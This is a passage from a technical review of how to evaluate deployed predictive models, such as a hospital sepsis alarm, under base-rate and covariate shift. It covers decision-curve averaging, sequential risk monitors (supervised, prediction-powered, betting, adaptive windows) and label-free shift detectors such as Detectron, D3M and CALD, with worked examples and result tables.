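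*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) assesses 32 measures for medical use. It recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve.

Decision curves for two models often cross, so the reader has to decide which range of thresholds matters more. The researchers who developed decision curves have generally avoided averaging them, partly because the average has no clear meaning. In 2017, one of these researchers, Vickers, and two colleagues criticised the Brier score because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the expected cost over only plausible thresholds, with the base rate held fixed.

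Flores and colleagues use the example of tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Recommendations for the risk at which women should take it range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of them trained for a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, this model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, its average loss was about 18% lower than theirs. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

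### Averaging over a range of base rates

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, also by Flores and colleagues, instead fixes the costs and lets the base rate vary. The method needs one set of test cases with known outcomes, and it simulates other base rates by changing how much each case counts. Let π₀ be the base rate in the test data, π the base rate in a possible new environment, and c the cost threshold, 1/11 in the running example. The measure, called prior-adjusted maximum net benefit, is

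$$B(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{y_i}\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_0}\right)^{1-y_i}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_i(\pi)=y_i\bigr]$$

Here y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, so the exponents give each case the weight for its own class. The last factor is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The decision ŷ comes from adjusting the case's score to the new base rate and comparing the result with c. In terms of the usual rates,

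$$B(\pi)=\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\,\frac{c}{1-c}\,\text{specificity}$$

with both rates measured after the adjustment. This version gives credit for healthy patients left alone, where ordinary net benefit subtracts false alarms. At any one base rate the difference is the same for every rule.

The measure assumes that someone adjusts the scores at every new base rate, so it does not describe a frozen rule. At a base rate of 1%, an adjusted version of the running alarm with normally distributed scores gets a B of 102.3 per 1,000 patients. Flagging nobody gets 99, and the frozen alarm gets 97.1. An analyst can score a frozen rule with the same formula by keeping the original decisions.

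The last step is to average B over base rates from a lower limit a to an upper limit b. The method gives equal weight to equal distances in log odds, because the frequency of a disease can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. If the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half of the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000.

The average has a simple form because each case has a base rate π* at which flagging it begins to pay. A patient with a score of 1.28 in the running example, right at the frozen cut-off, has a π* of 5.9%. If the patient is sick, the adjusted alarm is right at every base rate above 5.9%, and if the patient is healthy, it is right at every base rate below. When π* lies outside the range, the method moves it to the nearest limit. The average is then

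$$\bar B=\frac{1}{\Lambda}\left[\underset{\text{positives}}{\text{mean}}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi^*}{1-b}+\frac{c}{1-c}\;\underset{\text{negatives}}{\text{mean}}\,\ln\frac{\pi^*}{a}\right]$$

where Λ is the width of the range in log odds. (The formula printed in the paper is equivalent except for an extra factor of 2, which must be a slip, since it would give a perfect rule twice the highest possible score.)

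Reweighting test cases is valid only under label shift, where the proportion of sick patients changes but the distribution of inputs within the sick and healthy groups stays the same. The paper therefore confines the method to problems such as diagnosis, where the outcome causes the inputs. The assumption can fail even in diagnosis, as the results for Epic's updated sepsis model suggest.

The paper's experiment used predictions of death for intensive care patients in eICU, an American database. In the public part of the data, both accuracy and AUC were higher for African American patients than for white patients. With both groups adjusted to the same death rate, the model did worse for African American patients across the range. It ranked them better, but its probabilities for them were badly calibrated. However, the confidence intervals were too wide to support a conclusion about either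 group, and in the full database the model performed similarly for both. The experiment shows how the method can separate a difference in base rates from a difference in prediction. It does not test whether a hospital that chose models this way would make better decisions after a real shift.

### Thirty imaging tasks

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, tested thresholds and scores under simulated shifts on a larger scale. The team trained neural networks on 30 public tasks, with images including X-rays, brain scans and pictures from inside the bowel. Each dataset had between 1,200 and 121,583 images. The team tested each network on a set with equal numbers of every class, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest.

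Calibration generally got worse as the class frequencies moved away from those in development. In the 24 yes-or-no tasks, thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best after the shift. The team recalibrated the scores using an estimate of the new class frequencies and no new labelled images. Compared with uncalibrated scores, this reduced the expected cost by 25% on average, counting both errors as equally bad, and it still helped when the estimates were slightly wrong. Of 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

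Godau and colleagues created the shifts by sampling images from the same sources, so label shift held by design. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients, so the gain could be smaller there.

Many summary measures also change with the base rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is popular in imaging, is the correlation between a rule's decisions and the true outcomes. For the alarm in the running example, under label shift, it is 0.70 at a base rate of 50%, 0.56 at 10% and 0.23 at 1%. Someone comparing the published figures could easily mistake them for the scores of three different alarms.

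### The average environment or the worst one

The company with three alarms has ruled out the middle one and still has to choose between the other two. Under label shift, the cost of a frozen alarm is a straight line in the base rate. Per 1,000 patients, with a miss costing 10, it is 100 + 1,900π for the original alarm and 20 + 4,980π for the strict one. For base rates between 0.1% and 5%, the company could score them in at least four ways:

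| Score | Original alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, equal weight on all base rates | 148 | 147 |
| Average cost, equal weight on all log odds | 124 | 83 |
| Highest cost | 195 | 269 |
| Largest excess over the best policy at the same base rate | 92 | 74 |

The two averages differ because the log-odds scale puts 58% of the weight on base rates below 1%, where the strict alarm has a much lower loss, while the ordinary scale puts only 18% there. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming how common each kind of hospital is, and the company should check that assumption against its list of customers.

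Averaging makes sense when gains in one place can make up for losses in another. A company that serves hundreds of hospitals, or a hospital whose base rate changes with the seasons, will get results close to the average. But the weights have to be close to how often each base rate actually occurs. For example, raising the lowest possible base rate from 0.1% to 1% shrinks the strict alarm's lead on the log-odds scale from 41 units to 3.

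Guarding against the worst case makes more sense when nobody can justify a particular set of weights, or when good results at other hospitals don't help the patients at the worst one. It also suits a fixed limit on cost. If no hospital may have a cost above 200, the original alarm is acceptable over the whole range, but the strict alarm fails at base rates above 3.6%.

However, the highest cost can be a misleading guide to the worst case. Both alarms have their highest cost at a base rate of 5% because there are more sick patients to miss, so this score reflects only how they perform at hospitals with that rate. Measuring the excess over the best policy removes that effect. The original alarm's largest excess is 92, at a base rate of 0.1%, where its cost is 102 and the cost of flagging nobody is 10. But any worst-case score depends heavily on the limits of the range. If the highest possible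 base rate is 6% instead of 5%, the strict alarm's largest excess rises from 74 to 105, and the original alarm becomes the better choice.

If the company can measure each hospital's base rate before installation, it can supply the strict alarm to hospitals below 2.6% and the original alarm to those above. The largest excess over the best policy then drops to 15, even though neither alarm changes after installation.

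## Detecting rising error when outcomes are observed

A company can match its alarms only to the base rates hospitals have on the day of installation, so somebody has to check afterwards whether the errors are getting worse. This is easiest when the hospital eventually learns which patients were ill, because it can then count the alarm's mistakes. It is still hard to tell a real increase from bad luck when new patients keep arriving and someone looks at the count every week.

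### Why repeated tests give false warnings

Suppose a hospital tests every week whether the alarm's error rate has risen, using a test with a 5% chance of a false warning. If the error rate never changes and each test uses only that week's patients, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If each test instead pools all patients to date, this chance grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. But repeated testing will still eventually give a false warning, because chance will at some point push the observed error rate any fixed number of standard errors above the true rate.

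Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this on simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on an average, allowing a 10% chance of error. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

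One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks. If the first check gets half of it, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets about 0.01%. The evidence needed for a warning then grows as fast as the data, so the bound never becomes tight. Reducing the shares more slowly avoids this, but the bound is still too cautious because the correction ignores the overlap between checks.

An anytime-valid bound solves the problem differently. It is a whole sequence of lower bounds L₁, L₂, … on a quantity R, with the property that

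$$P(R \ge L_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta$$

An ordinary bound guarantees this for only one t, chosen in advance. With an anytime-valid bound, the hospital can check the results after each patient and stop at any time, and the chance that the bound is ever wrong is still at most δ. However, it has to be looser than an ordinary bound at any single t.

### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to build a monitor, a second program that issues a warning when the alarm's risk has risen too far. Risk is the expected loss. In the simplest case, every error has a loss of 1, so the risk is the error rate. The monitor needs true labels, which are the recorded outcomes of at least some patients.

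Before installation, the hospital tests the alarm on labelled cases that played no part in training, and calculates an upper bound U₀ on its risk. Suppose the alarm makes 110 errors on 1,000 cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_S)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2000}}\approx 0.039$$

if the bound may be wrong with a probability δ_S of 5%. The upper bound is therefore 14.9%. The hospital also chooses a tolerance ε, say 5 percentage points, below which it regards an increase as benign.

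After installation, the monitor tracks the running risk, the average of the true risks R₁ to R_t in all periods so far. As labels arrive, it calculates the average observed loss and subtracts a margin to get an anytime-valid lower bound L_t. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, and is smaller if the losses vary little. The monitor issues a warning when

$$L_t > U_0+\varepsilon$$

which in this example means when L_t passes 19.9%. If the running risk is really within the tolerance, a warning can occur only if U₀ was too low or some L_t was too high. The chance of ever giving a false warning is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, where δ_T is the permitted error of the lower bound.

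The guarantee holds however the patients change, provided that their results are independent and the loss has a maximum. But it limits only false warnings. In this example, the monitor would probably never give a warning if the error rate rose from 11% to 19% and stayed there. Testing on 10,000 cases before installation would reduce the Hoeffding margin to 1.2 points and the warning line to 17.2%. Bounds that adapt to the observed spread of the losses also reduce the margin. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas' simulations, such a bound had a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 cases.

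They also tested the monitor on handwritten digits, using a network trained on clean images. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error rate beyond the tolerance. Moving the digits within the image did, although this barely affects how easily a person can read them. A test for any change in the data would not have distinguished these cases. In another simulation, they tried such a test on a benign drift, in which the base rate rose slowly from 10% to 45%, and a harmful one, in which it rose slowly from 50% to 85%. The test behaved much the same in both.

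### Putting unequal costs into the loss

Weighting all errors equally can hide a harmful shift. If the base rate rises from 10% to 40%, the alarm's error rate rises only from 11% to 14%, which is within the tolerance. But if a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the alarm's weighted error total per 1,000 patients rises from 290 to 860.

The loss can therefore depend on the true class. Dividing all costs by the largest keeps the loss between 0 and 1, so a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.1. The alarm's risk is then 0.029 at a base rate of 10% and 0.086 at 40%. The tolerance must be on the same scale, where 0.01 would allow an extra cost of 100 original units per 1,000 patients.

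Weighting the errors makes the risk harder to estimate. The Hoeffding margin for 1,000 cases is still 0.039, which is larger than the original risk. The margin is this wide because the inequality allows for the widest possible spread of losses, while 89% of the alarm's losses are zero. A bound that adapts to the actual spread is almost necessary here.

A monitor for rising loss will also miss a fall in the base rate to 1%, because the alarm's loss then drops to 119, even though the loss from flagging nobody would be only 100. To detect this, the hospital could monitor the alarm's loss minus the loss from flagging nobody, and issue a warning when the average difference is above zero. The difference is bounded, so the same method applies. But it averages only 0.019 units per patient at this base rate, and even a single ordinary test would need several thousand patients to detect it.

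### How a good record delays the warning

The running risk includes every period since installation, so a long good record can conceal a recent deterioration. Suppose the risk is 0.10 for 100 periods and then jumps to 0.20. After k more periods the running risk is

$$\frac{100\times 0.10+k\times 0.20}{100+k}=0.10+0.10\times\frac{k}{100+k}$$

It takes another 100 periods to rise by 0.05. After 1,000 good periods it would take another 1,000. These delays would occur even if the true risks were known, and gathering enough evidence would add to them.

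Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of monitoring. The running risk is the right quantity for a hospital that has budgeted for a certain average cost over the life of the alarm, but not for a hospital deciding whether to keep using the alarm tomorrow, because last year's good results are irrelevant to that decision.

One way around this problem is to start a new test in every period and issue a warning as soon as any test does. Good results from earlier periods don't delay a recently started test. With endless new tests, however, a false warning is bound to come eventually, so the guarantee is instead about how long that takes. If each test has a probability δ of a false warning, the average time to a false warning is at least 1/δ periods, according to a classical result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite. For a probability of 1%, that is at least 100 periods.

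*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes an alternative that calculates one set of confidence bounds forwards from the first case and another backwards from the latest, and signals a change when the two no longer overlap. When the method is applied to harmful shifts, the expected delay in detection is shorter for larger increases in risk.

### Adding labels made by a model

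True labels can be slow to collect. If a doctor has to review each chart to establish whether the patient had sepsis, a hospital may label only a few charts a day. A language model could label the rest, but it would make mistakes. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the doctors' labels to correct for those mistakes.

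Suppose the model labels 1,000 charts, and by its labels the alarm was wrong on 8% of them. Doctors label another 100 charts and find that the alarm was wrong on 14. By the model's labels it was wrong on only 9 of those 100, so the model understates the error rate by about 5 points. The corrected estimate is 8% + 5%, or 13%. In general,

$$\hat R=\eta\,\underset{\text{unlabelled}}{\text{mean}}(\tilde\ell)+\underset{\text{labelled}}{\text{mean}}(\ell)-\eta\,\underset{\text{labelled}}{\text{mean}}(\tilde\ell)$$

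where ℓ is the loss according to the true label, ℓ̃ is the loss according to the model's label, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The example uses η = 1, and with η = 0 the estimate ignores the model altogether. The two terms with η cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. This requires the doctors' charts to come from the same distribution as the others. If doctors review only the difficult charts, the correction will be wrong.

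A bad model can still make the estimate noisier. Suppose there are 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one and the two kinds of loss have equal variance. With full reliance on the model, the variance of the estimate, as a multiple of the variance from true labels alone, is

$$\tfrac{1}{15}+2-2\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between the true loss and the loss according to the model. At a correlation of 0.9 the variance falls by 73%, but at any correlation below 0.53 it rises. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η continually, using the previous 60 steps to estimate how informative the model is. The current step's data must not influence η, or the estimate could become biased.

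Even then, an informative model helps only if the lower variance outweighs the effect of a wider range of estimates. With η above zero, individual estimates can fall below 0 or above 1, and this wider range loosens the bound.

In the experiments on images and language models, the monitor got one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. The image test used a network that recognises objects in small photographs, and the noise in the photographs increased over time. The true risk passed the tolerance at step 600. The supervised monitor, which used only the true labels, gave a warning at about step 800. The prediction-powered monitor, which also used labels from a larger network, gave one at about step 760. A monitor with no true labels gave no warning during the test. When the monitored network labelled the images itself and the loss was the squared error of its probabilities, the supervised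 monitor gave a warning at about step 790 and the prediction-powered monitor at about step 760.

In the language-model test, a small model answered questions from public benchmarks, and from step 200 onwards it also received questions too hard for it. The true risk passed the tolerance at step 280. The supervised monitor gave its warning at about step 530, and the prediction-powered one at about step 500. Warnings came earlier with a better labelling model. With adaptive η, the average warning came at step 509 when a small open model supplied the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. With η kept at 1, the averages were 528 and 461.

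In the third task, from telecommunications, a base station with 16 antennas estimates the statistics of a radio channel once and keeps using them. As the direction of the signal changes, the estimates become outdated and decoding gets worse. Each transmission block contained one additional symbol known in advance, which served as a true label, and 32 data symbols unknown to the station, which were labeled with the decoder's own output. The prediction-powered monitor again gave earlier warnings on average than the supervised one.

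The additional labels modestly shortened the delay between the risk passing the tolerance and the warning, from 200 steps to 160 in the image test and from 250 to 220 in the main language-model test. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false warning, which is more than many hospitals would accept. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays for both monitors.

### Testing by betting

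Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, replace the running risk with the risk at each moment. Their monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the loss will exceed a fixed limit ε. If z is the loss on a case and λ is the stake, the wealth after t cases is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

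With a limit of 15% on the error rate and a constant stake of 0.4, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.34 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.94. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 1. At any lower rate, the bets lose money on average, whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. A monitor that warns when the wealth reaches 10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever giving a false warning.

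If the error rate is 20% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 10 after about 255 patients. If the error rate is 10% for the first 100 patients and then rises to 20%, the wealth typically shrinks to 0.07 before the rise and then takes about 550 more patients to reach 10. An early period of low error therefore delays this warning too, and Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the change.

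In practice, the monitor sets each stake from earlier losses. It bets more when their average is far above the limit and nothing when the average is below it, which protects its wealth while losses are low. But if the average covers the whole record, a long run of low losses delays betting after losses rise, because the average takes a long time to pass the limit. A sliding window lets betting resume sooner by averaging only the most recent losses.

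In one experiment, a program had to recognise images unlike its training data, and such images became more common in steps. The monitor tracked many thresholds at once, with a 10% limit on the error rate and a 10% chance of a false warning. The table compares the monitor with a simple running average that triggers a warning as soon as it passes the limit.

| Losses used | Delay, running average | Thresholds with too many false warnings | Delay, betting | Thresholds with too many false warnings |
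|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps | 0% |
| Last 200 | 180 steps | 4% | 355 steps | 0% |
| Last 50 | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps | 0% |
| Last 10 | 37 steps | 73% | 394 steps | 0% |

The running average is faster at every window length, but with short windows it gives too many false warnings to be useful. Unlike the monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed, it has no safety margin. A version of the test based on bounds similar to theirs also kept false warnings under control, but took 807 steps without a window.

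More labels per step shorten the delay too. With ten labels per step and a window of 50, the betting monitor needed 176 steps instead of 349. But it used about 1,760 labels in that time instead of 349, so a hospital that pays for each label would have spent five times as much.

The window matters more on longer records. In a test with about 12,000 readings from a ship's gas turbine, whose compressor slowly deteriorated, the betting monitor had an average delay of 1,416 steps without a window and 394 with a window of 50.

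Testing the risk at each moment also changes what counts as a violation. An alarm with an error rate of 20% in influenza season and 8% for the rest of the year averages below a 15% limit but exceeds it every winter. With that limit, a betting monitor may justifiably give a warning, but a supervised monitor should not. The betting test also doesn't need independent cases, which is useful in a hospital where patients infect one another.

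### Adaptive windows and moving calibration curves

A sliding window has a fixed length, which somebody has to choose before knowing how fast the environment will change. Adaptive windowing (Adwin), an algorithm by Bifet and Gavaldà, adjusts the length to the data. It stores recent losses and considers every way to split them into an older and a newer part. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* describes how Adwin compares the average losses of the two parts and drops old data when the difference exceeds a threshold. The window therefore grows while the losses are stable and shrinks after a change.

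In the earlier example, 100 periods at a risk of 0.10 are followed by 20 at 0.20, and the running risk rises only to 0.117. But splitting the record at the change gives averages of about 0.10 and 0.20, and the difference would be the same after 1,000 good periods. The newer part still needs enough cases to rule out chance. According to *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a survey of detection methods, Adwin places the change at the split with the largest difference, so someone who wants to repair the rule knows which data reflect the new conditions.

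*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* combines adaptive windowing (Adwin) with a continually updated calibration curve, which converts a predicted risk into the risk estimated from recent outcomes. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical risk models that used the system. After each outcome, the algorithm slightly adjusts the curve to fit the result. A standard method called Adam controls the size of the adjustments, so that the curve follows real changes without changing sharply after every patient. The calibration error is the gap between a patient's predicted risk and the curve's estimate. Adwin receives the series of these errors and issues a warning only if they increase.

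If the base rate in the running example falls to 1%, the curve for flagged patients moves from 47% towards 7.5% as outcomes come in, and their calibration error approaches 40 points. The system would therefore detect a change that a monitor for rising cost would miss.

Calibration error can also rise when no decision needs to change, because the predicted and true risks may still be on the same side of the threshold. It is an early sign that a threshold may no longer suit its environment, but the hospital still has to work out how much harm the change does.

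In the simulations in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, the window that accompanied each warning consisted mostly of data from after the change began, so it is a reasonable starting point for updating the model. Adwin's usual guarantee is weaker than those of the other monitors because it limits the chance of wrongly dropping data at any one step, not over the whole period of use. A hospital that runs Adwin for years should therefore expect some false warnings.

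### Choosing a monitor

These studies measured delays on different tasks and under different limits on false warnings, so delays of 349 steps in one and 160 in another do not show which method is faster. The methods also have different requirements.

| Method | True labels | What lengthens the delay | Assumptions and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised monitoring | At least one in most periods | A long good record, few labels | Bounded loss and independent cases; limits false warnings over the whole period |
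| Prediction-powered monitoring | As few as one per period, plus model-made labels | A long good record, a poor labelling model | The same, and true labels from the same distribution as the other cases |
| Betting | At least one in most periods | A late change, badly chosen stakes | Bounded loss and a limit fixed in advance; limits false warnings over the whole period |
| Adaptive window with calibration curve | A steady supply of outcomes for scored cases | Few cases since the change | Limits false cuts at each step only |

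A hospital that would find it disruptive to switch off the alarm has good reason to prefer a guarantee that covers the whole period. If it also cares more about its current error than its average error since installation, betting with a sliding window is the best choice. Prediction-powered monitoring is worth the extra work when true labels are scarce and a good labelling model is available. An adaptive window can run alongside either method to identify which data to use for a repair after a warning.

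None of these methods can correct for a biased choice of labelled cases. If doctors test only the patients the alarm flags, they never discover its misses. In the running example, the monitor would then record the 90 false alarms but none of the 20 misses, and would calculate the cost per 1,000 patients as 90 instead of 290.

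## Judging a shift when outcomes are missing or late

Some outcomes arrive too late for any of these monitors. A bank may learn only months after lending that a customer has defaulted, and a streaming service can't be sure a subscriber has left until the account has been inactive for a while. In the meantime, the people running the rule have only its inputs and scores. They may be able to tell from these that the environment has changed, but not how the change has affected the errors.

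### Identical inputs, different errors

Suppose the alarm in the running example starts flagging 34% of patients instead of 17%, and nobody knows yet which of them are ill. As before, assume that there are only two kinds of patient, the flagged and the unflagged, and that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Per 1,000 patients, the cost depends on the kind of shift:

| Kind of shift | Patients ill | False alarms | Misses | Cost |
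|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 176 | 180 | 16 | 339 |
| Label shift | 343 | 66 | 69 | 751 |

The alarm used to cost 290. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 100, the covariate shift is benign and the label shift is harmful, though the unlabelled data are the same in both cases. Without any assumption about the shift, the cost could be anything from 0, if all the flagged patients are ill and nobody else is, to 6,940, if none of the flagged patients are ill and everyone else is. More unlabelled data would not narrow this range, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the share of patients flagged, now 34%.

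Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an analyst who knows everything about the old environment and the exact distribution of inputs in the new one can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift fixes P(Y given X) in the new environment. Anyone who knew P(Y given X) could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is sufficient. In an example with two bell curves, one for each class, Garg and colleagues show that any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other, whatever the classifier.

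### Testing whether the inputs have changed

The simplest approach is to assume that errors grow when the inputs change, and then test whether the inputs have changed. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could have come from the same distribution. One such test trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on cases it has not seen, the distributions differ. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar cases are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Some tests use the rule's scores instead of its inputs.

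These tests react to harmless changes too, as they did to the simulated benign drift described earlier. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a formula that explains why. Let r be how many times as common a case, meaning an input together with its outcome, is in the new environment as in the old one. Let ℓ be 1 if the rule gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. If every kind of new case already occurred in the old environment, then

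$$\text{new error rate} - \text{old error rate} = \underset{\text{old cases}}{\text{mean}}\bigl[(r-1)\,\ell\bigr]$$

Cases that the rule gets right add nothing to its error count. Of every 1,000 patients, the alarm gets 890 right, and these patients could become older or heavier on average without causing any more errors. A test on age or weight would still detect the change.

In one experiment, a model trained on labelled income data for men in the 1994 US census was then given data on women. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, but an MMD test on the inputs still raised an alarm every time. Input tests can also miss a concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

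### Reweighting old cases

Importance weighting estimates the cost itself. It takes old cases with known outcomes and counts each one according to how much more common its input has become:

$$\text{estimated cost} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)}\,\text{cost}_i$$

In the example, flagged patients are twice as common as before, so each counts double. Each unflagged patient counts as 660/830, or 0.80. The original 90 false alarms become 180 and the 20 misses become about 16, which gives the cost of 339 in the table. The method assumes covariate shift and that every kind of new patient occurred among the old ones.

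With many input variables, nobody knows the two probabilities, so analysts usually train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and convert its predictions into weights. They often cap the weights so that the estimate doesn't depend mostly on a few old cases.

An analyst who assumes label shift can weight the cases by outcome instead. This requires an estimate of the new base rate, which the analyst can get from predictions on unlabelled cases. Each sick patient then counts 3.4 times and each healthy one 0.73 times, which gives the cost of 751. Both sets of weights reproduce the new share of flagged patients exactly, so the analyst cannot tell from the unlabelled data which set is right.

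### Relying on the model's confidence

If the scores are calibrated, we can use them to estimate the errors. A flagged patient with a 47% risk counts as 0.53 false alarms, and an unflagged patient with a 2.4% risk counts as 0.024 misses. Adding these up for 340 flagged and 660 unflagged patients gives a cost of 339 again.

This assumes that the scores are still calibrated in the new environment, but after a label shift they are not. At a base rate of 1%, the alarm's scores imply 57 false alarms and 22 misses per 1,000 patients, for a cost of 272. The real cost is 119.

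Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on their original data are seldom calibrated on new kinds of data. Their method, average thresholded confidence, does not need full calibration. It uses labelled old cases to set a confidence level t so that the share of those cases below t equals the error rate on them. The share of new cases below t is then the estimated error rate in the new environment. If the alarm is wrong about 110 of 1,000 old patients, t separates the 110 least confident decisions from the rest. If decisions on 180 of 1,000 new patients fall below t, the estimated error rate is 18%.

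The method relies on the same t working in both environments, which it often roughly does. Across benchmarks of images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues accept that their method, like every such method, must fail for some shifts. The method also counts errors without separating misses from false alarms, so a hospital could not calculate the cost of those errors directly from its estimates.

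Any method of this kind fails when a model is confidently wrong, like the toxicity classifier that Sahoo and colleagues disturbed.

### Making a model contradict itself

Disagreement methods check how firmly the old data determine the predictions on new cases. If two models fit the old labelled data equally well but give opposite answers for many new cases, the old data provide little reason to believe either model on those cases. These methods assume that a rule makes more errors where models that fit the old data can disagree.

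*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which trains a small group of models to agree with the original model on old data and disagree with it on the new batch. It flags a harmful shift if they disagree with the original unusually often on the new batch. Each check requires further training, and the old training data must stay available, which can be a problem with patient records.

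*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both. The model's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single one. The monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges, calculates how often each set differs from the model's usual predictions, and records the highest rate. Before deployment, it repeats this on many batches of old cases to establish which rates are normal. After deployment, it raises an alarm if the rate on a new batch is above, say, the 95th percentile of the old rates.

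If nothing has changed, D3M raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. Its guarantees for harmful and benign shifts hold only under further assumptions about the shift. In tests that included heart disease data, tissue images and hospital records, it raised few false alarms on benign shifts and detected harmful ones about as well as other methods.

Like the confidence methods, D3M depends on the model's confidence. Varying only the last layer produces little disagreement, so the monitor also draws each alternative prediction at random according to the predicted probabilities. Disagreement is therefore high when the score is near 50% and almost disappears as it approaches 100%, so D3M will probably miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

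### CALD and tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL don't suit methods that retrain or alter a model built for one task. They learn from millions of synthetic tables and then keep the same weights for every task. The user supplies labelled rows, called the support set, together with new rows, and the model predicts the missing labels immediately. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues designed a disagreement method for such models, called Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD). It works as follows:

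1. Choose 1,024 labelled old cases as the support set and another 128 as an "anchor". Keep both fixed.
2. Take a batch of 128 other cases, without their labels, and record the model's predictions for them.
3. Train the model's last layers for 50 small steps to predict the true labels of the anchor and, at the same time, to contradict the recorded predictions for the batch.
4. Record how well the model now predicts the anchor, then restore its original weights.

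For a yes-or-no task, step 3 reduces the loss

$$\underset{\text{anchor}}{\text{mean}}\bigl[-\ln q(y\mid x)\bigr]+\underset{\text{batch}}{\text{mean}}\bigl[-\ln\bigl(1-q(\hat y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where q is the predicted probability, y the true label and ŷ the recorded prediction. CALD runs the procedure on 50 batches of old cases and stores the final value of the first term, the anchor loss, each time. It then runs the procedure on a batch of new cases and raises the alarm if the anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the stored values.

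It may seem odd that a low loss sets off the alarm. When the batch resembles the anchor, the model uses the same features to predict both, so learning to contradict itself on the batch makes it worse on the anchor. When the batch is unfamiliar, the two tasks interfere less and the anchor loss can fall further. To a first approximation, one training step of size η changes the anchor loss by

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert^2-\eta\,\langle g_a,g_e\rangle$$

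where g_a and g_e are the gradients of the two terms. Their inner product is typically negative for familiar batches, which slows the fall, and closer to zero for unfamiliar ones. CALD therefore assumes that this interference weakens when the model is about to make more errors.

Each of the 14 test datasets divides naturally into old and new cases. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues called a shift harmful if TabPFN's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With 1,280 cases, chance alone would produce a drop that large at most 5% of the time. The last three columns show the share of new batches that set off an alarm.

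| Data and change | Accuracy, old → new | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | | | |
| Census incomes, men to women | 82.0% → 91.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission, emergency to elective patients | 88.6% → 90.9% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 64.5% → 63.0% | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| Credit default, university to graduate school | 84.7% → 81.9% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
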